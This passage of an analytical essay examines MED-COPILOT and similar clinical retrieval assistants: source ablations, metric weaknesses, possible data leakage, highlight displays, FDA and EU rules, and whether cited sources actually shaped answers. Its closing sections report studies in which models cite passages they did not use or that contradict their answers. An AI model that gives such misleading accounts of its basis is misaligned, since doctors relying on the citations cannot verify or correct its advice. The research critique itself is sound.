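The model did best with both sources on, and guidelines alone helped more than similar patients alone. One would expect this on exams, which mostly test general medical knowledge.

It is harder to say how much each source contributes. On MedQA, patients alone add 0.005 and guidelines alone add 0.024, for a total of 0.029. Turning on both adds 0.066, more than twice as much. On MMLU-clinical, the separate gains of 0.046 and 0.084 total 0.130, but both sources together add only 0.103. The difference is the interaction between the sources:

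interaction = gain from both − gain from patients alone − gain from guidelines alone

It is +0.037 on MedQA and −0.027 on MMLU-clinical. The effect of either switch therefore depends on the position of the other:

| Change | MedQA | MMLU-clinical |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on patients while guidelines are off | +0.005 | +0.046 |
| Turn on patients while guidelines are on | +0.042 | +0.019 |
| Turn on guidelines while patients are off | +0.024 | +0.084 |
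| Turn on guidelines while patients are on | +0.061 | +0.057 |

On MedQA, switching similar patients on or off has about eight times as much effect when the guidelines are on as when they are off. Someone who tried it only with the guidelines off would conclude that similar patients hardly matter.

The shortfall on MMLU-clinical probably arose because the two sources corrected some of the same answers, and each corrected answer counts only once. Adding the separate gains would have given a nearly perfect score of 0.998. The surplus on MedQA is harder to explain. Some questions may need both sources, for example a past case that points to the diagnosis and a guideline that gives the treatment, but Chen and colleagues did not check this.

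Chance may also have affected these results. Chen and colleagues give no margins of error and do not say how many questions they used. MedQA's standard English test set has 1,273 questions. On a test of that size, the gain from similar patients alone would be about six questions. The interaction would be about 47 questions, which is harder to attribute to chance.

The ablation also lacks a control with randomly chosen patients. Adding records of intensive-care and simulated patients raised the MMLU score by 0.046, which is surprising because many MMLU questions ask for a medical fact and describe no patient. The control would have shown whether the patients' similarity caused the gain or whether almost any clinical text in the prompt would have helped.

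When a user switches off the similar patients, MED-COPILOT loses its MedQA lead over ordinary RAG, which searches plain text without a graph. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.870 on MedQA with MED-COPILOT's guidelines alone and 0.885 with ordinary RAG. On MMLU-clinical, it scored higher with the guidelines alone, at 0.952 compared with 0.887. Chen and colleagues don't explain what the ordinary system searched, so the reason for the MedQA result is unclear.

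The full system also raised the MedQA scores of two other models, Gemini 2.5 (from 0.867 to 0.937) and DeepSeek-Chat (from 0.809 to 0.864). Chen and colleagues did not test the sources separately with either model, so the evidence for an interaction between the sources comes from one small model. Newer models start with higher scores on tests like these, so either source has less room to improve them.

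### What each source adds to a treatment plan

Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to clinical work. They converted 1,000 intensive-care notes from MIMIC-IV to the SOAP format and gave the model everything except the plan. The model wrote a plan, and software compared it with the recorded one.

The software used several measures to compare the new text with a reference text. BLEU counts how many short phrases in the new text also appear in the reference. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 count shared words and shared pairs of words, while ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. METEOR also counts synonyms and related forms of a word as matches. BERTScore compares the embeddings of the words.

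| Measure | Neither | Patients | Guidelines | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.012 | 0.028 | 0.031 | 0.035 |
| METEOR | 0.282 | 0.315 | 0.310 | 0.321 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.301 | 0.324 | 0.352 | 0.380 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.064 | 0.099 | 0.115 | 0.124 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.144 | 0.159 | 0.258 | 0.291 |
| BERTScore | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.840 | 0.851 |

Again, the model did best with both sources. Guidelines alone raised ROUGE-L far more than similar patients alone did, but the model scored slightly higher on METEOR with similar patients alone, so the ranking of the two sources depends on the measure.

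None of these measures can tell whether a plan is safe. Suppose the recorded plan for a patient like the woman was "Restart apixaban and review in clinic in four weeks", and a model produced one of these:

- "Withhold apixaban and review in clinic in four weeks" shares eight of nine words in the same order, for a ROUGE-L score of 0.89, although it recommends the opposite treatment.
- "Resume the anticoagulant with an outpatient appointment next month" means nearly the same as the recorded plan but shares no words with it, so it scores 0.

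METEOR and BERTScore would give the reworded plan a higher score, but they could still give a high score to the plan that withholds the drug, because it differs by only one word.

The recorded plan may not be the best one, either. Lu and colleagues compared DoctorRAG's answers with the reference answers for 50 cases, using a language model as the judge and two human experts to verify its choices. The judge preferred the generated answers in over 90% of comparisons, which shows that an answer can differ from the reference and still be judged better. This does not prove that the generated answers were better medicine, because comprehensiveness was one of the criteria and DoctorRAG's answers tended to be longer than the references.

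Retrieving similar patients may also raise the scores through style alone. Half of the stored records come from the same hospital as the test notes, and Chen and colleagues converted both to the same format. If a model picked up the records' typical phrasing, its plans would overlap more with the recorded plans without recommending better treatment.

### Could the test patients be in the store?

The store may contain the test patients' own records, which would be a more serious problem. The 1,000 test notes and 18,000 of the stored records all come from MIMIC-IV, and neither the July paper nor the March preprint by Chen and colleagues says that the team kept the two groups apart. The search would almost certainly rank a patient's own record first, and the prompt would then contain the plan that the model was supposed to write.

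The scores suggest that this seldom happened, or that it seldom helped the model. A plan copied word for word would score 1 on ROUGE-L. If similar patients made no other difference, copying in under 2% of cases would account for the whole rise from 0.144 to 0.159. The patient store also can't explain the larger gain from guidelines alone, because those prompts contained no patient records.

A milder form of overlap is harder to rule out. MIMIC-IV often includes several hospital stays for the same person. A record of an earlier stay would not contain the plan from the test note, but it would probably list many of the same illnesses and long-term drugs. To exclude this overlap, Chen and colleagues would have to separate the groups by patient, not just by stay. They could settle the question by reporting how they divided the data and, if necessary, repeating the test. The exam results don't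 have this problem because the questions don't come from MIMIC-IV.

As precautions, Lu and colleagues put about 80% of each dataset's patient records in DoctorRAG's store, tested on the rest, and excluded each test patient's own record and any other record with a similarity above 0.99. That threshold excludes only near-copies. In one of their examples, the closest match to a woman with itching and swollen joints had a similarity of 0.96. Her reference diagnosis was a bacterial skin infection, but the matched patient had keratosis pilaris, which causes small, harmless bumps on the skin. If such different patients can score 0.96, two visits by the same patient could easily score below 0.99 and stay in the store.

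Their ablation, which used the model DeepSeek-V3, shows smaller gains than MED-COPILOT's. NEJM-QA contains about 650 multiple-choice questions on kidney disease, and DialMed tests diagnosis from conversations between Chinese doctors and patients. The ablation has no run without retrieval, so the first row below comes from the paper's main results for the same model. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

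| Evidence in the prompt | NEJM-QA | DialMed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68.69 | 91.32 |
| Similar patients | 70.52 | 91.34 |
| Medical knowledge | 70.21 | 92.20 |
| Both | 71.73 | 93.56 |

Removing the similar patients from the full system lowered its NEJM-QA score by about 1.5 points, which is ten questions at most. Removing the medical knowledge instead lowered it by 1.2 points. Both sources seem to help slightly.

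The interaction between sources again differs between tests. On NEJM-QA, the separate gains total 3.35 points and the joint gain is 3.04. On DialMed, the separate gains total 0.90 points and the joint gain is 2.24. So the amount a source contributes is also not fixed in this second system, which uses other data and another model.

DoctorRAG's most striking result shows why the origin of the stored patients matters. On DDXPlus, a collection of about 1.3 million simulated patients, the model GLM-4-Plus diagnosed 82.07% of English cases correctly without retrieval and 98.27% with DoctorRAG. The same simulator rules generated both the stored patients and the test patients, so two patients with similar symptoms were likely to have the same disease, and symptoms are a less reliable guide in real patients.

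### Controls in other tools

An older system gave doctors finer control over what counted as similar. Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, built SMILY, which searches past cases for tissue images that resemble a new one. A pathologist could steer the search by cropping the image to the part that mattered, picking good examples from the results, or moving a slider for a medical concept such as fused glands.

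The sliders work on embeddings. Pathologists marked which of 100 images showed the concept, and software found the direction in the embedding space that best separated those images from others without it. Moving the slider shifts the search in that direction:

new query = original query + slider setting × concept direction

The system then returns the images closest to the new query. The nearest equivalent in MED-COPILOT would be a slider for λ, the fixed weight that balances keywords against embeddings.

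Twelve pathologists tried SMILY on prostate images that earlier pathologists had disagreed about. Each analysed three images with SMILY and three with a conventional ranked list. They rated the images they found with SMILY as more useful for diagnosis (4.7 against 3.7 on a seven-point scale) and reported less effort. They also rated SMILY as more capable (6.0 against 4.7). Using SMILY had no significant effect on the accuracy of their diagnoses, but with only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. Higher trust without measurably higher accuracy is still a reason for caution, especially as users can like controls that do nothing.

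The pathologists also used the controls in a way the designers had not planned. When SMILY returned something odd, they removed the feature they suspected and searched again to find out whether they or the software had made a mistake. The woman's doctor could likewise turn off the similar-patient source to see whether it was the reason for a cautious answer.

Documentation for several clinical assistants in use in 2026 describes other kinds of choice:

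- **ClinicalKey AI**, from the publisher Elsevier, has a control for the patient's age group (all ages, adult or pediatric). In its *ClinicalKey AI Get Started Guide* (2026), Elsevier lists the journals, textbooks, drug information and guidelines that the tool draws on, but describes no control for choosing among them. Elsevier's conventional search engine does let users limit a search to one type of content.
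- **Dyna AI**, part of the reference service DynaMedex, has an off switch in its settings, according to I.M. Matters (2025), a publication of the American College of Physicians. It turns off the AI as a whole and not one of its sources.
- **Dragon Copilot**, Microsoft's assistant for clinicians, comes closest to a source switch. Microsoft says clinicians can choose "if, and when" to draw on their own work information, such as an on-call schedule. For medical questions, Microsoft describes an approved external source "specified in the system", which suggests that someone other than the individual doctor selects it.
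- **UpToDate Expert AI** answers from the expert-written articles of UpToDate, a widely used medical reference, as described in Wolters Kluwer's *Fast, trusted clinical AI answers*. With one body of content, a switch between kinds of evidence would have little to do.

OpenEvidence, another assistant for doctors, instead has a new feature that grades the quality of the evidence behind each answer, according to Fierce Healthcare. A doctor can use the grade to discount a weak study, but by then the study may already have influenced the answer. Other products may offer more control than the few covered here.

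### Choosing the evidence that agrees

A source switch also makes it easier for a doctor to get the answer they already favour. Suppose the woman's doctor once restarted an anticoagulant in a similar patient, who then had a fatal bleed. The doctor leans towards withholding apixaban, but the assistant recommends restarting it. When the doctor switches the guidelines off, the assistant recommends withholding it. The doctor could reasonably feel that the past cases confirmed a sound instinct, although only the evidence the model received had changed.

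The more source settings a doctor tries, the more likely at least one answer is to support the doctor's view. If each of three settings had an even chance of doing so, and the answers were independent, the chance of at least one supporting answer would be seven in eight. Real answers come from the same model and the same case, so they are not independent and the risk is smaller, but it still grows with each added setting.

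Cai and colleagues raise the same concern about SMILY. Some pathologists refined their searches repeatedly and felt reassured as more images appeared in the category they already suspected. That reassurance was partly circular, because when a pathologist picks examples from the results, SMILY searches with the average of those examples' embeddings and ignores the original image. If the chosen examples all show one grade of cancer, the next search will probably return more of that grade, whatever the patient's tissue looks like. One participant worried about adding too much "subjective interpretation" in the hope of getting a particular response.

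Cai and colleagues found no sign that the tools made diagnoses worse, but they did not measure whether pathologists favoured evidence that supported their first impression. They suggest that software could point out searches the user has not tried, or alert the user when a refinement has strengthened the case for a different diagnosis. An assistant with source switches could similarly show the answers from all settings together, so that a doctor could not stop at the first one they agreed with.

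Doctors can also have good reasons to exclude a source. The woman's doctor might turn off the similar patients because half of the stored records describe people in intensive care and the other half are simulated. That reason would be just as good if all five similar patients had restarted apixaban. It would be safest to make the choice before seeing which treatment the evidence favours, but MED-COPILOT shows the evidence before offering the switches.

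## What the tools show and what regulators expect them to show

MED-COPILOT shows the woman's doctor two panels of evidence. The guideline panel summarizes advice from NICE and the World Health Organization, including treatment options, contraindications and reasons to escalate care. Provenance links connect the summaries to their source sections in the guidelines. The patient panel shows the record that the search ranked closest, with concepts such as symptoms, diagnoses and treatments marked in yellow or red.

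Chen and colleagues show one matched patient in their interface walkthrough, but refer to similar patient "cases" when describing what the doctor can add to the prompt. They do not say how many records the prompt holds. If it held five and the doctor could read only one, the other four would reach the model without anyone inspecting them.

### What a colour means

Yellow stands for "important" and red for "highly important". The software scores each concept by how similar its embedding is to the embedding of the query, then cuts the scores into two levels. Chen and colleagues give neither the cut-off nor the exact similarity measure. If they used cosine similarity, the usual choice, the rule would be

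concept score = cos(concept, query)

colour = red if the score is at least *t*, and yellow otherwise

where *t* is the cut-off. If *t* is 0.80, two concepts that score 0.79 and 0.81 get different colours, while two that score 0.81 and 0.99 look the same. Embeddings also tend to place a phrase close to its negation, so "no active bleeding" could easily turn red for a patient who has bled.

The query is probably the case description that the doctor locked at the start, because in the walkthrough the coloured record appears before the doctor asks anything. If so, the colours would be the same whether the doctor went on to ask about apixaban or about closing the left atrial appendage. They also cannot show what shaped the answer, because they appear before the model writes it.

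Suppose the closest match is the untreated patient with the inoperable bowel cancer. Like the woman, this patient had atrial fibrillation and high blood pressure and bled while taking apixaban. A developer asks the model 20 times whether the woman should restart the drug, then deletes one concept at a time from the matched record and asks 20 more times. All the figures are invented:

| Concept deleted from the record | Similarity to the query | Colour | Answers of "withhold" |
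|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 6 of 20 |
| High blood pressure | 0.86 | Red | 6 of 20 |
| Inoperable bowel cancer | 0.52 | Yellow | 15 of 20 |

High blood pressure is red because the woman has it too. Deleting it from the other patient's record doesn't change the model's answer, since her own case description still mentions it and it has little bearing on whether to restart the drug. The cancer is only yellow because nothing in her case resembles it, but it explains why the other patient's doctors stopped the drug and why their decision may not apply to her. Without the cancer, the record describes a very similar patient who went home untreated for no stated reason, and the model's answer becomes more cautious.

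This is probably a general weakness of colouring by similarity. The colours draw attention to what two patients share, but a doctor deciding how far to trust a match also needs to see how the patients differ.

The colours may not explain the match either. In the July paper, Chen and colleagues write that the interface highlights the attributes "contributing to each retrieved case". But a single concept's similarity to the query is not the mixed score that the search uses to rank patients. To measure its contribution, the software would have to remove the concept and score the match again:

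contribution to the match = match score with the concept − match score without it

If the keyword part gives less weight to common diagnoses, high blood pressure might contribute very little by this measure but would still be red.

### What changed between March and July

In March, Chen and colleagues described the coloured highlights as a way to quickly identify the case attributes most relevant to the clinical question. In July, they kept that description but added that the highlights are "navigation aids" and that readers should not interpret them as showing importance verified by clinicians or "causal importance".

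The warning is correct, and the example above shows why it was needed. But a doctor who sees a concept labeled "highly important" will probably take that to mean important for the decision. "Similar to your patient" would be a more accurate label. Chen and colleagues do not say whether the warning also appears in the tool, where a doctor who has not read the paper would need it.

In July they also acknowledged that, without a study of clinicians, they cannot tell whether the retrieved evidence, highlights and controls reduce mental effort or improve decisions. In the March preprint, they had mentioned only that the evaluation was limited to writing notes and answering exam questions.

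The revision left one mismatch between the abstract and the body of the paper. Both versions of the abstract state that users can "visualize token-level similarity contributions", which suggests a display of how much each word, or piece of a word, added to the match between two patients. The body of each version describes a coarser display, in which each whole concept gets one score that is reduced to one of two colours. Neither version contains a method for dividing a match score among words. The abstract may describe a feature that the team left out of the body, but it is more likely a loose description of the colours.

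In both versions, the walkthrough also ends with the same claim, that users can examine how different sources influence the model's reasoning. Users can get some evidence of that influence by asking the same question under different switch settings, with the complications already described, but they get none from the coloured record.

### What an inspecting clinician would also need

Links and colours let the doctor check what the search found. They help less in showing why it found those results, what it left out, and what the model then received. The table lists what else would help, and includes the provenance links for comparison.

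| What the doctor would need | Why it matters for this patient | Do Chen and colleagues say the tool shows it? |
|---|---|---|
| The original guideline text | A summary may lose "offer" or the clause about bleeding | Yes, through the links |
| The guideline's date | Evidence on restarting has changed since NICE's last review in 2021 | No. They record the source, section title and position of each passage |
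| The strength of a recommendation | The American advice on restarting is weak, and NICE's general advice is strong | No |
| Candidates that ranked lower | The second-closest patient may have restarted apixaban | No. They describe a ranked list, but the walkthrough covers only the closest patient |
| Similarity scores | The closest match may still be a poor one | No |
| The value of λ | It can decide which patient ranks first | No, and the papers do not contain it either |
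| Whether a patient is real or simulated | A simulated outcome is not evidence about treatment | No |
| The exact prompt | It would settle how many patients the model read about and what instructions it had | No. The software builds the prompt automatically |

A "no" here means that neither version of the paper mentions the item, though the public demonstration may still show some items marked "no". Chen and colleagues write that every retrieved item has a source link, which might reveal whether a patient is real, but it is unclear what the link would open. MIMIC-IV requires credentials, so most visitors to a public website could not open an original record there.

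Some of these items would help doctors more than others. A label reading "simulated patient" or "last reviewed 2021" takes up almost no space and could change how a doctor reads everything below it. The value of λ would mean little to most doctors, who would learn more from a note that a different patient ranks first when shared diagnoses count for less. A similarity score alone could mislead, since DoctorRAG gave 0.96 to two patients with quite different skin diseases. The score would be more useful next to those of the second and third patients, because a near-tie would show that ranking first meant very little.

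### The basis for a recommendation under US law

In the United States, whether a clinician can inspect the basis for software's advice also affects how the government regulates the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, which can include software that supports diagnosis or treatment. Congress exempted some of this software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. A software function is exempt if developers intend it to meet all four of these criteria:

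1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as an electrocardiograph.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical studies and guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when making a decision about a patient.

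The agency explains how it reads the criteria in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that does not bind developers. To meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling do the following:

- State the purpose, the intended users and the intended patients.
- Identify the information that the software needs about a patient, and how good the data must be.
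- Explain in plain language how the developers built and tested the software, including what data they relied on and what clinical studies found.
- Give the relevant facts about the individual patient, and point out anything missing or unexpected.

FDA also wants developers to identify the underlying sources, such as a guideline "with the date or version". It suggests explaining how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's details to a guideline's criteria. To avoid information overload, it advises developers to put what matters most for the decision first and make further detail available.

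Two of FDA's examples show that whether a program is a medical device can depend on what it displays. Both programs search a database of clinical studies and return a prioritized list of treatments, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer program meets the fourth criterion because it gives the doctor the full study reports, notes the strength of each study and identifies the studies that most closely matched the patient. The depression program does not provide the full reports, identify the closest studies or include considerations such as warnings from the drug labels, so it fails the criterion and is a medical device.

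MED-COPILOT is not on the market, but a company selling a similar tool could check it against this list. The links to guideline sections would help, but the missing guideline dates and the lack of a clinical study would count against it. Much of the other information could go in the labelling instead of on the screen. A manual stating that half the stored patients are simulated might satisfy FDA, but the doctor would not know from it whether the retrieved patient on the screen is simulated.

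The basis for a recommendation is harder to define when a language model produces it. If a program follows a guideline through fixed rules, a developer can show the doctor the whole basis by showing the guideline and the rule that applied. MED-COPILOT can show the text it placed in the prompt, but the model also draws on knowledge from its training, and the doctor cannot tell from the prompt which parts of the text affected the recommendation.

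FDA treats this kind of information as relevant. In another example, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases. It fails the fourth criterion partly because the doctor cannot learn "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". On that reasoning, colours that track similarity to the query would not be enough. Identifying the key variables for a language model would require context attribution, but FDA does not explain how a developer should do this. The law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) lists AI among the subjects on which FDA stayed silent. The guidance mentions AI as one of several methods that a developer might describe, but offers no separate advice on it.

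The wording of the answer could also matter. FDA reads the third criterion as covering options for a professional to consider, not a specific directive. A prioritized list of treatments for atrial fibrillation, one of FDA's examples, would qualify. An answer that says only "restart apixaban" might not, because this patient has other reasonable options. This is an inference, since FDA does not discuss a case like hers. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements.

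### Urgent decisions and automation bias

FDA issued the new guidance on January 6, 2026, replacing a 2022 version, and published a corrected text on January 29. The exemption itself did not change. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, describes the updates as incremental.

One of them concerns time-critical decisions. According to Covington, FDA had previously treated support for such decisions as failing the third criterion. It now deals with them mainly under the fourth, reasoning that someone who must act at once is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. According to an article in the National Law Review, FDA had left at least one passage tying urgency to the third criterion, perhaps by oversight. In its January 29 correction, FDA deleted a reference to time-critical decisions to make the text consistent with the earlier update.

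The new reasoning is easier to follow, but Covington expects the same software to remain under regulation. FDA still does not define "time-critical". The woman is at home three weeks after her bleed, so the decision about restarting apixaban can presumably wait for her doctor to read a guideline. A tool that advised an emergency team on reversing the drug while she was bleeding would almost certainly be supporting a time-critical decision.

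FDA says that automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's suggestions, gets worse in urgent situations, when people cannot properly consider other information. It distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a doctor follows bad advice, for example by restarting apixaban in a patient whose ulcer has not healed. In an error of omission, a doctor fails to act because nothing prompted it. For example, the doctor might never consider closing the left atrial appendage because the assistant did not mention it. FDA also says it will consider how automated the software is, but does not explain how much automation would be too much.

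It makes sense to regulate software for emergencies more strictly, because a doctor with no time cannot review the evidence. But having time does not mean a doctor will review it well, and physicians can misjudge how far a displayed source supports a claim even when they read it. FDA's only citation for its account of automation bias is a 2004 conference paper on decision aids for time-critical tasks. For some products, FDA does suggest usability testing, which would at least show whether doctors can follow the display.

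### Do other patients' records count as medical information?

The second criterion covers medical information about a patient and "other medical information". The woman's own history is clearly the first kind, and a NICE guideline is the second. FDA does not say which kind another patient's record is, so any answer is an inference from its wording.

FDA ties the category to "the clinical care of the patient", which more naturally means the person under treatment than any patient. Another patient's intensive care record would not fit that reading. The phrase "about a patient" could perhaps include anyone, since FDA lists discharge summaries as an example and describes the category as the sort of information that professionals exchange in a clinical conversation, and doctors do tell each other about past patients.

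Besides published studies and guidelines, FDA accepts information that someone has independently verified and validated as accurate, reliable and supported by evidence, and that omits nothing material. A single patient record doesn't meet this standard either. It may accurately describe one hospital stay, but nobody has validated it as a guide to treating someone else. It may also omit something material, such as the patient's frailty. A simulated record is even weaker evidence.

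FDA evidently does not object in general to software that compares a patient with similar ones, because it uses such a program to illustrate software that meets the fourth criterion. The program counts the daily steps of a patient with chronic lung disease and suggests follow-up. It shows the patient's average next to those of people in a database with similar age, severity and background.

This does not settle the question, because FDA's example applies only if the program also meets the other three criteria. FDA's examples for those criteria include almost the same program, but without the comparison with similar people. The comparison also uses group averages, which are closer to a reference range than to an account of one patient.

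On balance, a tool that retrieved only guidelines would have a good case for meeting the second criterion, but that case would be doubtful if the tool also retrieved individual patients. A developer might try to treat the two searches as separate functions, since FDA accepts that one product can contain both device and non-device software. That argument would be hard to sustain when a single answer draws on both searches. A source switch would probably not help either, because FDA looks at what the developer intends the software to do, and a developer who provides similar patients intends doctors to use them.

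### Certification rules in the United States and the EU's AI Act

Separate US rules cover electronic health record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies this software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programs. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the latest changes, explains that since January 2025 certified software offering a predictive tool has had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. These include who built and paid for the tool, what data it learned from, how well it performs and what its known risks are. In a letter opposing their removal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label.

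ONC's HTI-5 final rule, published on October 28, 2026, will end that requirement, along with a duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. The change takes effect on December 28, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, the congressional watchdog. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that developers will also no longer have to keep the attributes up to date.

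Nonalgorithmic reports ONC's reasons for the removal, which were that clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms falls under FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters argued that the labels' main readers had always been the hospital teams who choose, buy and monitor the software, rather than clinicians at the bedside.

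Both points can be true. The attributes describe a tool as a whole, so a hospital could have learned from them that half of an assistant's stored patients were simulated, but not which passage or patient led to a particular answer. Removing them leaves a gap for software that qualifies for FDA's exemption, because FDA does not review it as a device and the certification program will no longer require a description of it. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to ask for the same 31 attributes in their contracts.

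The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions that cover accuracy and limitations. Providers must also design the systems so that people can oversee them and stay aware of automation bias. Medical software generally counts as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for others. The later date probably applies to medical devices.

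## Whether the displayed sources are the ones that shaped the answer

Suppose the assistant advises the woman's doctor to restart apixaban and shows a guideline passage beside the advice. The doctor will probably assume that the passage applies to this patient, that it supports the advice, and that the model gave the advice because of it. The doctor can check the first two by reading the passage. To check the third, someone has to run the model again without the passage, or with a changed version of it.

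### Relevance, support and influence

A source is relevant if it bears on the question. Citation support is whether a cited text contains enough to back the claim attached to it. Source influence is how much the answer would change if someone removed or replaced the source. These invented examples show how the three can come apart:

| Displayed source | Claim in the answer | Relevant? | Supports the claim? | Influenced the answer? |
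|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record of a patient who restarted apixaban after an ulcer and bled again | "Restart apixaban" | Yes | No | No |
| Passage on apixaban after knee surgery | "Patients take apixaban twice a day" | No | Yes | No |
| Record of the untreated patient with inoperable bowel cancer | "Withhold apixaban" | No, her ulcer has healed | No | Yes |
| American advice that restarting "may be reasonable" | "Restarting is a reasonable option" | Yes | Yes | No |

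The bowel cancer record is the most dangerous for this patient, because it changes her treatment for a reason that does not apply to her. The problem with the American passage is the hardest to detect, because a doctor who read the passage carefully would find nothing wrong, even though the model would have given the same advice without it. The assistant might keep recommending apixaban even if the American societies later reversed their advice and the hospital updated its collection.

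*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. The paper uses the term "post-rationalization" for cases where a model answers from parametric knowledge and then finds a document to cite.

Checks on medical answers usually test only whether the sources support the answer, not whether they shaped it. In *Introducing Answered with Evidence*, Baldwin, Dinh and colleagues (2025) at Atropos Health had a language model judge whether the retrieved text was related to a physician's question, whether it directly answered the question, and whether the generated answer was grounded in it. An answer that passed all three tests got a green badge. Answers from the company's own library got one on 50.1% of questions, compared with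 44.6% and 21.3% for two services that searched published research.

Baldwin and colleagues define a grounded answer as one that relies only on the retrieved text. But their judge is given only the question, the text and the finished answer, so it can check whether the answer matches the text but not whether the text shaped the answer. The American passage in the table would therefore get a green badge whether or not the answer was based on it.

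### Why agreement does not prove influence

A model that answers "Paris" both with and without a passage naming Paris may have used the passage or ignored it. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain why it tests models with conflicting passages. If the passage names Rome instead, a model that follows it gives a different answer from one that relies on memory.

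Yu and colleagues ran this test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with short factual questions. They first recorded the model's answer with no passage, then supplied passages of several kinds. These are the results for the 113 questions that had complete results for every kind:

| Passage in the prompt | Model kept its own answer | Model gave the rival answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
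| Agrees with the model | 99.1% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Conflicts with the model | 31.0% | 63.7% | 5.3% |
| Conflicts, in different wording | 34.5% | 64.6% | 0.9% |
| Conflicts, with the words shuffled | 60.2% | 31.9% | 8.0% |
| Unrelated text of similar length | 88.5% | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| Mixed evidence for both answers | 64.6% | 7.1% | 28.3% |

The model had already given all of the first row's answers without a passage, so its near-perfect agreement with the passages there does not show that it used them. The conflict row shows that passages can strongly influence the model, which abandoned its own answer almost two-thirds of the time, but it does not show what produced the agreeing answers. A model that switches to "Rome" when a passage gives that answer could still have answered "Paris" from memory when the passage agreed.

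The share of rival answers fell from 63.7% to 7.1% when the evidence was mixed, the condition closest to a disagreement between a guideline and a past case. Suppose a model would recommend restarting apixaban without seeing any evidence, the guideline supports restarting, and the evidence from similar patients is against it. Yu and colleagues' result suggests that the model would often keep its original recommendation, and that the similar patients would influence its answer much less than they would alone. More than a quarter of the mixed-evidence answers did not clearly choose a side, so the doctor might also see more hedged answers, such as "restart with close monitoring".

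The test does not show that guidelines outweigh cases, because the two sides were the same kind of text. One side also always agreed with the model, so the effect of that passage cannot be separated from the effect of the model's own knowledge. In addition, the questions had short factual answers that could not both be correct, whereas a guideline and a patient record can both be accurate.

The rates also depend heavily on the material. On ConflictQA, another set of general-knowledge questions, the same model followed the conflicting passage 94.2% of the time. A hospital would have to measure the rate for its own assistant rather than assume either figure.

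### Changing a fact in the source

The same approach can test a single citation. A developer could edit the NICE passage so that it recommends offering an anticoagulant at a stroke score of 3 or more instead of 2, then ask the assistant for the threshold. An answer of "3" would show that the model used the passage, while "2" would show that it relied on its training, whatever it cited.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, changed numbers, mostly dates, in passages retrieved for general-knowledge questions. They tested six open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Depending on the model, 1.2% to 15.7% of the classifiable answers still gave the original value. Among the five models from one family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the largest, presumably because larger models retain more from training.

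The models also fell back on memory more often when the edit was less plausible. For one mid-sized model, the rate was 4.6% when the false date was off by two to five years and 16.3% when it was off by more than a century. Some of that resistance is desirable. In about a quarter of its cases, the largest model in the family gave both the date in the passage and the date from memory, and flagged that the source looked wrong. A doctor would want an assistant to do the same when it retrieves an outdated guideline.

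In the four larger models, remembered answers carried a citation about as often (89% to 100% of the time) as answers that followed the passage, so the presence of a citation did not help tell them apart. Abbas and colleagues also checked support automatically, using a program that estimates whether one text implies another, but it picked out the remembered answers no better than chance.

They say that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer, but this cannot fully explain the result, because their edits had removed the remembered value from every passage. The cited text contradicted the answer, and the checker missed the contradiction. In medicine, a checker with this flaw could miss the difference between a 2.5 mg dose and a 5 mg dose.

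Wallat and colleagues took short phrases from the answers of the model Command R+, pasted each phrase into another document, and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document 12% of the time when the document was random and 57% of the time when it was on topic but previously uncited. This is good evidence that the model often chose citations by matching words. Wallat and colleagues report that as many as 57% of citations were post-rationalized, but their experiment does not estimate how many ordinary citations are unfaithful, because ordinary documents do not contain planted phrases.

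*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) suggests one reason the displayed sources may not be the ones that shaped the answer. According to a summary by Abbas and colleagues, van Dort and Heuss looked inside one model and found that it chose citations by simple shortcuts, in a process that ran alongside the one producing the answer.

### Removing one source at a time

Editing a fact in a source to see whether the answer changes works well for thresholds and dates, but a patient record has no single fact to change. Context attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of a prompt influenced the answer, mostly delete text instead.

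The simplest is leave-one-out. The software takes the answer the model has already given and calculates how likely the model was to write it, first with every source in the prompt and then with one source missing:

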